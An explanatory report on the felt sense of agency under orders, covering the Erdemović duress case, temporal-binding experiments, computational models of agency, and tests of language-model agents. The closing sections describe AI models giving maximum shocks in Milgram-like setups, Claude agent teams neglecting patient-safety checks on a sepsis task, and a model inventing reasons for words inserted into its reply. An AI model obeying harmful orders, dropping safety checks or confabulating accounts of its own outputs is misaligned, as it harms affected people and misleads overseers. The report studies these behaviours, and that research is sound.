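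Judges McDonald and Vohrah, whose joint opinion for the ICTY (1997) set out much of the majority's reasoning, found no settled international rule on whether duress is a defence to killing. Most civil-law countries, such as Germany and Italy, allow the defence in principle for any crime, while England and most other common-law countries exclude murder. The judges found general agreement that a person who commits a crime under duress is less blameworthy. But they defined duress as an imminent threat to the defendant's life, so this principle does not cover someone who merely felt that the act was not her own.

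Cassese, who dissented, would have allowed duress as a defence to killing under four strict conditions. The defendant must have faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb, had no adequate way to avoid it, not done disproportionate harm, and not brought the situation on himself. Proportionality is the hardest condition to meet when the victims are innocent. Cassese thought it might be met if the victims would have died anyway, as when the rest of a firing squad would have shot them and the defendant's refusal would only have added his own death to theirs. A court could decide whether the four conditions were met without knowing how the shooting felt to the defendant.

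Cassese thought a court might ask how far the defendant had "willed" the crime, but he would judge this by conduct. A defendant who confesses and reports the crime at the earliest opportunity probably did not want it, whereas silence may suggest that the defendant went along willingly. This test is imperfect because people also keep silent out of fear, but conduct is still better evidence of what a person wanted than their estimate of an interval lasting a fraction of a second.

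In January 1998 Erdemović pleaded guilty to a war crime instead, and this time the prosecution agreed that he had acted under threat of death. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998) records that both sides recommended seven years and the judges imposed five. The judges took account of the duress and of his youth, confession, remorse and extensive help to investigators.

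The judges treated his feeling of helplessness with caution. He had told the court that he had no choice about becoming a soldier, joining the Bosnian Serb army or taking part in the Srebrenica operation. But he had saved a former comrade's life, disobeyed his commanding officer and, after the killings at the farm, refused to help shoot about 500 men held in a public building in Pilica. Three comrades supported that refusal. The judges concluded that he could act once he had weighed his options. They accepted that he had no real choice at the farm, but they based this on the real threat he faced rather than on his feeling of helplessness.

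Arguing that he felt little agency might even have hurt his case. The medical experts had reported that he did not feel guilty in a legal sense, because others had ordered him to shoot. The judges reduced his sentence partly because he admitted his guilt and regretted what he had done. A person can feel remorse for an act that hardly felt like his own, but the remorse is harder to believe if his lawyer insists on that lack of agency.

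### From a group average to one defendant

Suppose a court wanted to know how much agency a defendant had felt. In the first 2016 experiment, orders lengthened interval estimates by 67 ms on average. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that this difference varied between people with a standard deviation of about 100 ms. If the differences followed a bell curve, about a quarter of participants would have shown no lengthening or a shortening. Some of that variation is measurement noise, so orders may have affected more people than this suggests, but a defendant's results would contain noise too.

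A single person's average is even less informative. The published confidence intervals imply that people's average estimates had a standard deviation of about 115 ms under free choice and 135 ms under orders. Suppose an examiner who doesn't know the condition sees one participant's average and guesses "orders" if it exceeds 404 ms, about halfway between the two group averages. About 60% of people under orders would exceed that figure, as would about 39% of people choosing freely. If both conditions were equally likely beforehand, an average above 404 ms would raise the probability that the participant was under orders from 50% to only 61%.

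A court usually knows already whether there was an order. It would want to know whether the order made this defendant feel less agency. Nobody can calculate how accurately interval estimates show this, because there is no independent record of the feeling to check them against.

Testing a defendant both under orders and under free choice would account for how she uses the scale. But the test would use tones and small shocks, months or years after the crime, and a person's binding can vary from day to day. She could also cheat by writing down higher numbers under orders if her lawyer had explained the method.

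If a prosecutor argued that nobody could honestly feel less responsible for an act because of an order, an expert could cite group findings in which volunteers regularly report feeling this way. This would make a defendant's claim that she felt less responsible more plausible, but it would not show that she was telling the truth, since a dishonest defendant would make the same claim.

### Legal claims about the 2016 experiments

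Caspar and colleagues deny that their findings legitimise Nuremberg-type defences. They argue that society can still expect people to resist evil, and that it needs protection from harm whether or not the perpetrators felt agency. They also think the law can expect informed, rational people to know that they remain responsible even when they feel little agency.

The researchers also suggest that the law could shift its focus from people who obey orders to people who give them. In *Neuro Milgram*, a report for the British Psychological Society, Costandi (2016) puts this more strongly, writing that they argue the law "would do well" to make the shift. He also calls the effects "universal", while the researchers' article calls them "quite general across individuals". His readers could easily conclude that the experiments support milder treatment for people who obey orders.

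The Rome Statute already holds anyone who orders a crime responsible for it if the crime is committed or attempted. Military commanders are also responsible if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to stop or punish those crimes. A court can convict a commander without treating the soldier who committed the crime more leniently.

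Felt agency is also a poor reason for shifting attention to commanders, because they showed no stronger binding when they gave orders than when they watched. If weak binding excused the executor, it would excuse the commander too, which could leave nobody responsible for the crime. A better reason to focus on commanders is that they can start and stop crimes that many other people carry out.

### Arguments over mitigation

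The research is more likely to affect sentences than verdicts, because judges have more freedom when they decide on a punishment. The ICTY's statute followed Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter in allowing orders to count in mitigation. Brigaglia makes a cautious case for using the research in mitigation. He thinks it suggests at most that obeying makes it harder to judge an order on its merits, not that doing so becomes impossible or too much to ask, so it does not justify a general excuse. But if later work confirms the mechanism, he thinks it could help, alongside other factors, to identify cases in which a person's control was so impaired that she deserves reduced liability.

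Sentencing practice gives this idea some support. The ICTY judges McDonald and Vohrah note that English courts tend to treat an offence as less serious if the offender came close to having a defence, and that a Queensland statute requires courts to consider how far the offender is to blame. If people can partly lose their ability to examine an order, their blame could vary too.

However, nobody has shown that people with weaker binding are less able to examine or refuse an order. Even if a clue need not be conclusive, as Brigaglia could reply, weaker binding must at least be more common among people whose control was impaired than among those who obeyed with a clear head, and there is no evidence of that yet.

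Another argument for mitigation is that someone who sincerely felt like an instrument seems less blameworthy than someone who welcomed the order. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads, drew a similar distinction when it held that a subordinate who carries out a criminal order "with a malice of his own" cannot plead the order in mitigation. But his words, his zeal and his conduct when nobody was giving orders would be better evidence of that malice than interval estimates, which also lengthen under harmless orders.

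A critic might object that mitigation rewards people for switching off their judgement. Brigaglia himself points out that people sometimes give up deliberate control by choice, as in the samurai ideal of absolute obedience to a lord. Existing law treats comparable choices strictly. The Rome Statute denies the defence of intoxication to people who got drunk knowing they were likely to commit a crime, and Cassese would deny the defence of duress to anyone who knowingly joined a unit intent on breaking the laws of war.

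A defender of mitigation can answer that a conscript did not choose the training that taught her to obey without thinking, so a court could be more lenient with her than with a volunteer who sought out a criminal unit. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how each of them came to obey, and both might give the same interval estimates.

### Keeping obedience under deliberate control

Brigaglia is more interested in prevention than in excuses. Armies need soldiers who obey promptly but who also notice when an order is wrong and refuse it. He argues that lawmakers cannot achieve this just by telling subordinates to be responsible. They first need a realistic model of how people should obey, then training and working conditions that encourage that kind of obedience, and then legal rules that match it. He cites a chapter by his colleague Spena, who finds that domestic criminal law shifts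 between a standard of blind obedience and one under which subordinates must judge every order.

Brigaglia proposes that soldiers carry out ordinary orders at once but learn to recognise suspicious ones quickly, almost by intuition, and pause to examine them before acting. He accepts that courts may punish soldiers only for obeying manifestly criminal orders, but he thinks a well-run institution needs a stricter standard, because an order can be improper without being obviously criminal.

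He hopes that training that restores the sense of agency would make this kind of scrutiny easier. His main reason for optimism is the results for Belgian senior cadets, although they do not show that training caused the difference. A more direct test would randomly assign some soldiers to a course on examining orders, then include a few unlawful orders in a routine exercise. If trained soldiers questioned 60% of the unlawful orders and untrained soldiers 30%, with no delay in carrying out the lawful ones, the course would be worthwhile even if it did not change the trained soldiers' interval estimates.

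## Models that compute whether an outcome is one's own

Experiments on acting under orders record time estimates, ratings and brain responses, but they do not explain how the brain gets from a key press and a tone to the feeling of having caused the tone. Several researchers have modeled that step as a calculation with definite inputs, which makes it possible to check which inputs an order would change.

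### The comparator model

The best-known calculation comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, explain it with the example of someone who wants a light to be on:

1. The goal leads the motor system to compute a command for a hand movement that will press the switch.
2. The hand moves. Meanwhile a copy of the command goes to a "forward model", which predicts what the person will see.
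3. The light comes on, or it does not.
4. The brain compares the prediction with what the person actually sees. If they match, she has a strong sense of agency. The larger the error, the less she attributes the outcome to herself.

There is much evidence that such errors matter. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews experiments in which people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When the virtual hand moved at an angle to their own, they were more likely to attribute its movement to somebody else.

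By itself, though, this model predicts no effect of orders. The forward model works from the motor command, whatever the person's reason for issuing it. In the 2016 experiments, both keys produced the same tone after the same range of delays, whether the agent had chosen the key or been ordered to press it, so the prediction, outcome and error were the same in both conditions. The passive condition differed because there was no motor command to copy. The model therefore groups obedience with voluntary action, but the interval estimates under orders were closer to those for passive movement.

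Chambon and colleagues add an earlier source of agency, how easily a person selects an action. In one experiment they describe, an arrow flashed too briefly for people to notice. They then pressed a left or right key in response to a second, visible arrow, and a coloured patch appeared. They felt more control over the colour when the hidden arrow had pointed the same way as their response, although the colours were equally predictable in both cases. In a later version, the timing was changed so that matching arrows slowed people down, but they still felt more control after them. The feeling therefore did not come from noticing how fast they had responded.

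Ease of selection does not obviously explain the effect of orders either. Being told which key to press should make selection easier than it is in a free choice, and so strengthen the sense of agency. An order would make selection harder only for someone inclined to press the other key.

Schreiner and colleagues argue that the brain compares the outcome with the goal and does not need the forward model's prediction. In each of their two experiments, 16 people moved a pen to try to hit a target on a screen, without seeing their arm or the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. People's ratings of control followed the colour, and the accuracy of the movement had little or no effect. The Bayes factors favouring the goal-based model were all above 10⁹². These exaggerate the certainty, because the statistical model let people differ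 in their average ratings but not in how strongly the colour affected them. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have claimed control when the target turned green simply because success is pleasant.

The experimenters assigned the goal by telling participants which target to hit, yet participants still felt more in control when that target turned green. If this model is right, an order should weaken the sense of agency only in people who do not adopt the ordered outcome as their goal. The model's prediction for the experiments on orders is unclear, because the tone was nobody's goal in either condition.

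### A Bayesian model of binding

Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019) model temporal binding itself in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*. Their model treats the person as an observer who has to work out when she pressed the key, when the tone came, and whether the key press caused the tone.

She has no direct access to the true times of the action and the outcome, tₐ and tₒ. She has only sensory signals that arrive at times τₐ and τₒ, with random jitter whose standard deviations are σₐ and σₒ:

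P(τₐ | tₐ) ∝ exp(−(τₐ − tₐ)² / 2σₐ²)

P(τₒ | tₒ) ∝ exp(−(τₒ − tₒ)² / 2σₒ²)

She also has expectations. The variable ξ is 1 if the action caused the outcome and 0 if the two are unrelated. If they are causally linked, she expects a typical delay μₐₒ between them, give or take σₐₒ. If they are not, any pair of times is equally likely:

P(tₐ, tₒ | ξ = 1) ∝ exp(−(tₒ − tₐ − μₐₒ)² / 2σₐₒ²)

P(tₐ, tₒ | ξ = 0) ∝ 1

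Her belief in a causal link before the trial is the causal prior, P(ξ = 1). After the signals arrive, she compares the best causal explanation with the best non-causal one, taking the maximum over tₐ and tₒ in each case:

r = max P(tₐ, tₒ, ξ = 1 | τₐ, τₒ) / max P(tₐ, tₒ, ξ = 0 | τₐ, τₒ)

If r is below 1, she takes the signals at face value. If it is above 1, she infers a causal link and adjusts both times:

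t̂ₐ = τₐ + (σₐ² / σₜₒₜ²)(τₒ − τₐ − μₐₒ)

t̂ₒ = τₒ − (σₒ² / σₜₒₜ²)(τₒ − τₐ − μₐₒ)

Here σₜₒₜ² = σₐ² + σₒ² + σₐₒ². The perceived times of the two events shift toward each other when the signals are further apart than she expects, and away from each other when the signals are closer than she expects. The perceived time of the event with the less precise signal shifts more.

### A worked example

Legaspi and Toyoizumi took the average delays and the jitter from the 2002 experiment with the rotating clock, in which the tone came 250 ms after the press. For voluntary presses, the signal of the press arrives 6 ms late on average, with a jitter of 66 ms, and the signal of the tone arrives 15 ms late, with a jitter of 72 ms. For simplicity, they fixed the spread of the expected delay, σₐₒ, at 10 ms. They then fitted the two remaining values to the results, which gave an expected delay of 230 ms and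 a causal prior of 0.9.

Suppose that on one trial each signal arrives with its average delay, so that τₐ = 6 and τₒ = 265. The signals are 259 ms apart, 29 ms more than the observer expects. The total variance is 66² + 72² + 10² = 9,640. The ratio r is about 86, so she infers a causal link.

- The press moves later by (4,356 ÷ 9,640) × 29 = 13.1 ms, to 19.1 ms.
- The tone moves earlier by (5,184 ÷ 9,640) × 29 = 15.6 ms, to 249.4 ms.

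The interval shrinks from 259 to about 230 ms. When a magnetic pulse makes the hand twitch, the movement signal arrives 83 ms late. The two signals are then only 182 ms apart on average, less than the person expects, so the interval stretches. The model produces both binding and its reverse without a term for intention.

The formulas fit the data only roughly, and Legaspi and Toyoizumi describe the match as qualitative. Averaged over many trials, the formulas give a shift of 13 ms for a voluntary press and 15 ms for the tone, while the experiment found 15 ms for the press and 46 ms for the tone. A 2013 experiment by Wolpe and colleagues separately supports the principle that imprecise signals shift more. It used background noise to make the tone harder to hear, and the tone's shift grew from 51 ms when the tone was clearest to 105 ms when it was least clear.

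### What an order would have to change

The model has no term for who chose the action, so an order could affect binding only by changing one of the existing quantities. Legaspi and Toyoizumi mention the 2016 experiments only in passing, and the application of their formulas here is this report's own.

The table shows what happens to the voluntary condition when one quantity changes and the others stay the same. The last column shows the "confidence in the causal estimate", the peak probability of the causal explanation, which Legaspi and Toyoizumi propose as a measure of the feeling of agency. This confidence is high when the causal prior is high, the signals are precise and their timing fits the expected delay. The figures are for a trial with average signals and are scaled so that free choice equals 100.

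| Change under orders | Average binding | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (same as free choice) | 28 ms | 100 |
| Causal prior falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 23 ms | 55 |
| Causal prior falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 1 ms | 11 |
| Jitter of the press rises from 66 to 90 ms | 28 ms | 85 |
| Signal of the press arrives 20 ms later | 9 ms | 100 |
| Expected delay rises from 230 to 250 ms | 9 ms | 100 |

A lower causal prior is unlikely to explain the reduced binding under orders, although it is the obvious candidate if binding reflects causal belief. The prior has to fall a long way to change binding much. To reduce binding by 21 ms, the size of the effect in the Utrecht replication, it would have to drop from 0.9 to about 0.15. An agent who has heard a tone after each of several hundred key presses is unlikely to think there is only a 15% chance that the press causes the tone.

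A small delay in registering the press has the same effect much more easily. Such a delay could occur if the agent were still attending to the experimenter's voice. Orders would then reduce binding without changing the model's measure of felt agency. Halving the causal prior would cut that measure by almost half but barely change the time estimates. So even in a model that links binding to the feeling of agency, either can change a lot while the other hardly changes.

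These figures depend on parameters for a clock task with a constant delay, whereas most experiments on orders used interval estimates and varied the delay. The parameters are also uncertain. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) was the first study to fit the model to individual trials. Seventy-six people did the clock task online, with tones 0, 250 or 500 ms after the press.

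Some version of Bayesian causal inference gave the best fit for 56 of the participants. When Tanaka fitted the 2019 version, however, the causal prior averaged about 0.5 and the expected delay about 96 ms. With an expected delay of 230 ms, a tone with no delay should seem to move away from the press, yet people still showed binding overall. They seem to expect their actions to have effects almost immediately. Another 15 people were best fitted by a model in which they sometimes reported the wrong event. For example, they might give the time of the tone when asked about the press, an error that looks like binding when responses are averaged.

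Fitting the model to the same people under orders and under free choice would show which quantity changes. Average estimates cannot show this. Asking after each trial whether the press had caused the tone would also help, because in the model the interval shrinks or stretches only when the person infers a causal link. A lower causal prior should therefore produce more trials with no shift, while a later signal of the press should weaken binding a little on nearly every trial.

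Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues (2025) propose a related model in *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*, in which people respond less to a sensation when they infer an internal cause for it. This inference is closer to judging "was it me?" than to judging whether a press caused a tone. But an executor's own movement is an internal cause regardless of who ordered it, so this model also needs an extra assumption about orders.

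### An artificial agent with a sense of control

Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, built a program that computes how much control it has and uses the result to choose its actions. The program steers a spaceship down a screen, past obstacles and through zones where the ship drifts sideways. Some of these zones have borders of a different colour, and others are unmarked.

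The program has two layers. The lower one makes quick corrections to the ship's movement, and the upper one chooses the strategy, such as which side of an obstacle to aim for. Each keeps its own running value for the sense of control. The lower value ŝˡ changes at each step according to how well the actual movement m′ matches the intended one:

new ŝˡ = old ŝˡ + K × (p(m′) − old ŝˡ)

Here p(m′) is high when the match is close, and K sets how much weight the latest evidence gets. The upper value changes more slowly. Every 50 ms, it rises by 0.1 if the lower value is above it and falls by 0.1 if the lower value is more than 0.1 below it. When the upper value drops below a threshold, the program picks a new strategy.

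Suppose both values are 0.8, K is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. The ship starts to drift, and the match falls to 0.4. The lower value drops to 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.6, which brings the upper value down to 0.7. If the match is still 0.4 at the next update, the lower value drops to 0.5 and the upper value to 0.6. The upper value is now below the threshold, so the program changes course.

Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, testing the lower layer alone and nine combinations of K and the threshold on each of six short levels. The sense of control tended to be higher just after a change of strategy than just before it, so the changes usually helped by the program's own measure, but they did not reliably prevent crashes. A higher threshold led to more changes of strategy but not fewer crashes. Crashes were fewest when K was 0.5, which weighted both layers equally. Each combination apparently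 ran only once per level, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The program's sense of control is a number that affects its behaviour, so that number is a functional counterpart in the strict sense. The researchers do not claim that the program experiences anything.

Kahl and colleagues do not discuss orders, but their formulas compare a movement with the intended movement regardless of where the intention came from. If a human operator chose the strategy, the program would compute the same sense of control as before, as long as the ship went where it should. An order would matter only if it stopped the program from changing a failing strategy. In the experiments with shocks and fines, the executor's key press did not fail in this way, so a person whose sense of control was computed like the program's would show no effect of orders.

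### Empowerment

All these models start from an action that has already happened, whereas empowerment measures what an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options.

Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions A could carry about what it senses afterwards, S:

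E = max I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. If every action has one certain result, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Two keys that reliably do different things give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which drops to 0.53 bits if each key has the other's effect 10% of the time. A single working key gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

An agent's empowerment depends on which results are counted. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit with a "sensor" that selects the part of the world an agent seeks to control. In the 2016 experiments, an agent with a free choice had 1 bit of empowerment over the victim's money or pain, but her choice of key gave her none over the tone whose delay she had to estimate.

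*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Kulakova and colleagues in which people's sense of agency was strongest when alternative actions led to different outcomes. This is some evidence that the sense of agency depends on that difference. But in Barlas and Obhi's experiment, binding was stronger when participants had seven buttons to choose from than when they had one, even though every button produced the same tone. If that result holds up, binding responds to the number of available actions even when they all have the same outcome.

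### Does an order remove an option?

In the Utrecht replication, only the ordered key worked, so an order reduced the agent's empowerment over the other player's money from 1 bit to 0. In Caspar's later experiments on disobedience, both buttons worked whatever the order, so the agent's empowerment stayed at 1 bit. Salge and colleagues define empowerment on the assumption that the agent is free to take any action, so a refusal that would embarrass her or lose her 5 cents counts as much as one with no consequences for her.

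A penalty does affect this measure if it removes later options. Consider an agent who faces two decisions in a row, each with two possible results. With no threat, she can reach four end states, which gives 2 bits. If she will be shot for refusing the first time, she can reach only three, two by obeying and one by refusing, which gives 1.58 bits. If refusing the first time is physically impossible, she can reach two, which gives 1 bit. By this measure, an order under threat of death falls between a free choice and no choice.

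*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats costs differently, defining "feasible empowerment" to include only sequences of actions that the agent's initial budget can cover. An agent with a budget of 10 has 1 bit if refusing costs 8, but none if it costs 12. This fits the common idea that some refusals are too much to ask, but the abrupt cut-off is artificial. Limiting the average cost over many trials would make the change more gradual. An agent whose budget let her refuse only one order in ten would then have 0.47 bits.

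A second measure, goal revelation, helps capture what is odd about someone who could refuse but always obeys, which the discussion so far does not. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines it as the information that a course of events carries about which goal a person was pursuing. Goal revelation can never exceed empowerment, and it is zero when people act the same way whatever their own goals. The paper is about AI assistants and the power that people keep when they use them, but the measure also applies to obedience.

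Suppose that half of all agents want the money and half want to spare the victim, and that the order is always to harm.

| Situation | Empowerment over the victim's fate | Goal revelation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice, everyone follows her own goal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Order, only the ordered key works | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Order, both keys work, everyone obeys | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Order, both keys work, those who want to spare the victim refuse half the time | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |

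In the third row, the order leaves every option open, but what people do no longer depends on what they want. Most volunteers who could have refused and did not are in this situation. An observer cannot tell from their key presses which of them wanted the money.

Goal revelation does not measure success, because if someone secretly swapped the two keys, each press would still reveal the agent's goal but never achieve it. It also does not measure a feeling, since it describes a pattern across people with different goals, not any one person's experience. But the second and third rows suggest how it could be used in an experiment. If interval estimates were equally long in both cases, binding would depend on whether people act on their own goals. If the estimates were longer only when the second key was dead, binding would depend on the options people have.

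## Testing for a counterpart in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions and takes actions, such as running commands or editing files. A functional counterpart of the reduced sense of agency would be a difference in how the agent represents, reports or follows up an outcome, depending on whether it chose the action or was ordered to take it. For example, it might check the results of actions it chose but not of those it was ordered to take. This difference would not show that the agent felt anything.

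In a functional comparison, "chose" means only that the instructions left two actions open and the system's own processing settled which one it took. Language models pick their words partly at random from learned probabilities, and Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this randomness amounts to neither choice nor authorship. That may be right about moral responsibility, but a functional comparison doesn't need such a strong sense of choice.

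Interval estimates do not work for these systems. A person who waits for a tone has some sense of how long the wait lasted, whereas a language model processes nothing between issuing a command and receiving the result. The model can calculate the delay if the result has a time stamp and can only guess if it does not, and neither answer could reveal a shortened experience of time.

Other implicit measures look more promising. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares how favourably a model rates an action when the conversation presents it as the model's own and when it does not. A higher rating in the first case would suggest that the model classes the action as its own, without anyone asking it whose action it was. If orders weakened self-attribution, this difference in ratings should be smaller for ordered actions.

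A counterpart might also appear in how a model learns. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) describes a language model playing simulated slot machines, with 40 free choices and 40 forced ones in each mixed block. The researchers estimated how strongly it learned from results that were better or worse than expected, and found no asymmetry between the two when its choices were forced. But the forced trials were meant to give the model extra information, so they resemble watching more than obeying. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that free choice also affected how far OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a humanlike tendency towards cognitive consistency.

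### Words inserted into a model's reply

The best-known experiments on whether a model can tell its own output from someone else's come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It first published them in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, along with variants trained to refuse less often. The main test had three steps:

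1. The model read an unremarkable sentence and a request to name the word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The models typically disowned the word. Lindsey then repeated the test after changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this pattern to the activations as the model processed the sentence before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and in the examples he gives, it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

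Each comparison used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey tried five strengths of the added pattern at many depths in the network, and the drop in disowning in Opus 4.1 was largest slightly past the network's midpoint. Two controls support his interpretation. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops, and many other models showed smaller ones.

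The figure of about 20% that often appears in discussions of this work comes from a different experiment, in which Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an injected "thought". At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The size of the effect in the inserted-word test is less certain than its existence. Lindsey compared models by their largest drop across all depths and strengths, and the largest of many noisy figures tends to be too high. He also counted a reply as accepting the word if the model first claimed it and then backed away from that claim.

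Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether a word fits what its earlier activations had prepared. This check resembles the comparator model of human agency and has the same limitation when applied to orders. If a user orders the model to say "bread", the order itself puts bread into the earlier activations, so the word should pass the check. The test can therefore show whether a word came from the model's own processing, but not whether the model treats a commanded word differently from a freely chosen one.

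### Replications and criticism

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ran the closest later test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and none of its own unaltered replies. With the most effective prompting, it flagged 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

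Models also often returned to their usual preference without reporting that anything was wrong. Across models and types of insertion, the accuracy of their reports hardly correlated with how often they returned (r = 0.08). Foreign style mainly affected the reports, while a foreign preference mainly affected the behaviour. An experiment on orders should therefore measure both reports and behaviour, just as experiments on people measure both ratings and binding.

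Wang and colleagues also found reasons to distrust self-attribution scores. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to label programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. In some transcripts, hidden formatting tags revealed that text had been inserted. Opus 4.5 labelled as not its own 88% of transcripts that appeared to show it behaving very badly, but this test included no genuine examples of its own bad behaviour for comparison.

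*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own text once developers have trained them beyond text prediction. In its detection test, researchers told Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that they had written the start of its answer half of the time, and that it should look for abrupt changes of style. The model could therefore reach a correct verdict by reading the text closely, as any outsider might.

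Most other follow-ups concern injected thoughts rather than inserted words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic finding in Qwen-32B, an open-weight model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is unusual but do not reliably identify it, and tend to guess common, concrete words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model represents its own state even when its detection is accurate, or only responds to an irregularity and reports it. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) describes such self-reports as narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

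A LessWrong blog post, *Introspection or entropy*, gives a more deflationary explanation based on 14 open-weight models, attributing the shift towards "yes" to how confident the model already was in answering yes or no to that prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no false alarms across varied prompts and traced detection to computations spread over several directions in the network, which is evidence against the simplest versions of this objection. These disputes do not undermine Lindsey's control with unrelated words, because general confusion would not explain why the matching word mattered.

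### Responsibility in teams of agents

An agent can also act as if a problem is somebody else's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

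It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

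Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents on a team leave problems to one another that they would have dealt with if working alone. The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though a team has nine members who could run the test.

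Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced it by 84%, to 4 points. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 16%, which was not significant. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random but did not control whether they ran tests, so the 84% is not a causal estimate. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to support them with quotations.

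Putting one programmer in charge of safety raised the team's sepsis score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably help. Responsibility seems to have changed behaviour when one identifiable agent held it and had the authority to act.

This is a functional difference in how agents follow up on outcomes, but orders did not cause it, because the single agent was also working under instructions. Unlike the programmers, it had the whole task and no colleagues, so a programmer that ignored a fault in another part of the work may have been keeping to its assignment. The study used only Claude models. Its method of scoring transcripts would still suit an experiment on orders.

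### Language models in Milgram's experiment

Several researchers have put language models in the position of Milgram's participants. The most detailed study is Pihlakas and Dagohoy's *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (2026), which ran 11 open-weight models 30 times in each of eight conditions, for 2,640 runs. A simple program played the experimenter and the learner, and the model could press 12 shock buttons in turn or refuse. When the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times per run.

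The results varied more across models than the title suggests. In the condition closest to Milgram's, models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs, or 20%, compared with 65% of Milgram's participants. Three small models accounted for 63 of those 65 runs. But most models pressed high-numbered buttons at least once before refusing, often while expressing distress.

Two of the variations raised obedience. When the researchers deleted the model's own comments from the conversation and kept only its button presses, the number of final shocks rose from 65 to 105. When they inserted every second press themselves, as if the model had made it, the number rose to 101. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in the conversation. The researchers scored presses, refusals and whether replies were coherent and correctly formatted, but not whether a model attributed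 the shocks to itself, which would have been especially interesting to know when some presses were inserted.

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a similar study in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team ran agents based on two versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi 80 times, and 79% of the runs reached 450 volts. Afterwards the agents rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. These ratings show that the agents could rank the acts, but not whether they classed the acts as their own. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, so some of the obedience may have been role-play.

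Studies of rank also measure compliance. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) includes a test of harmful compliance modelled on Milgram's experiments. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which lower-ranking agents were more likely to follow unsafe requests from higher-ranking ones.

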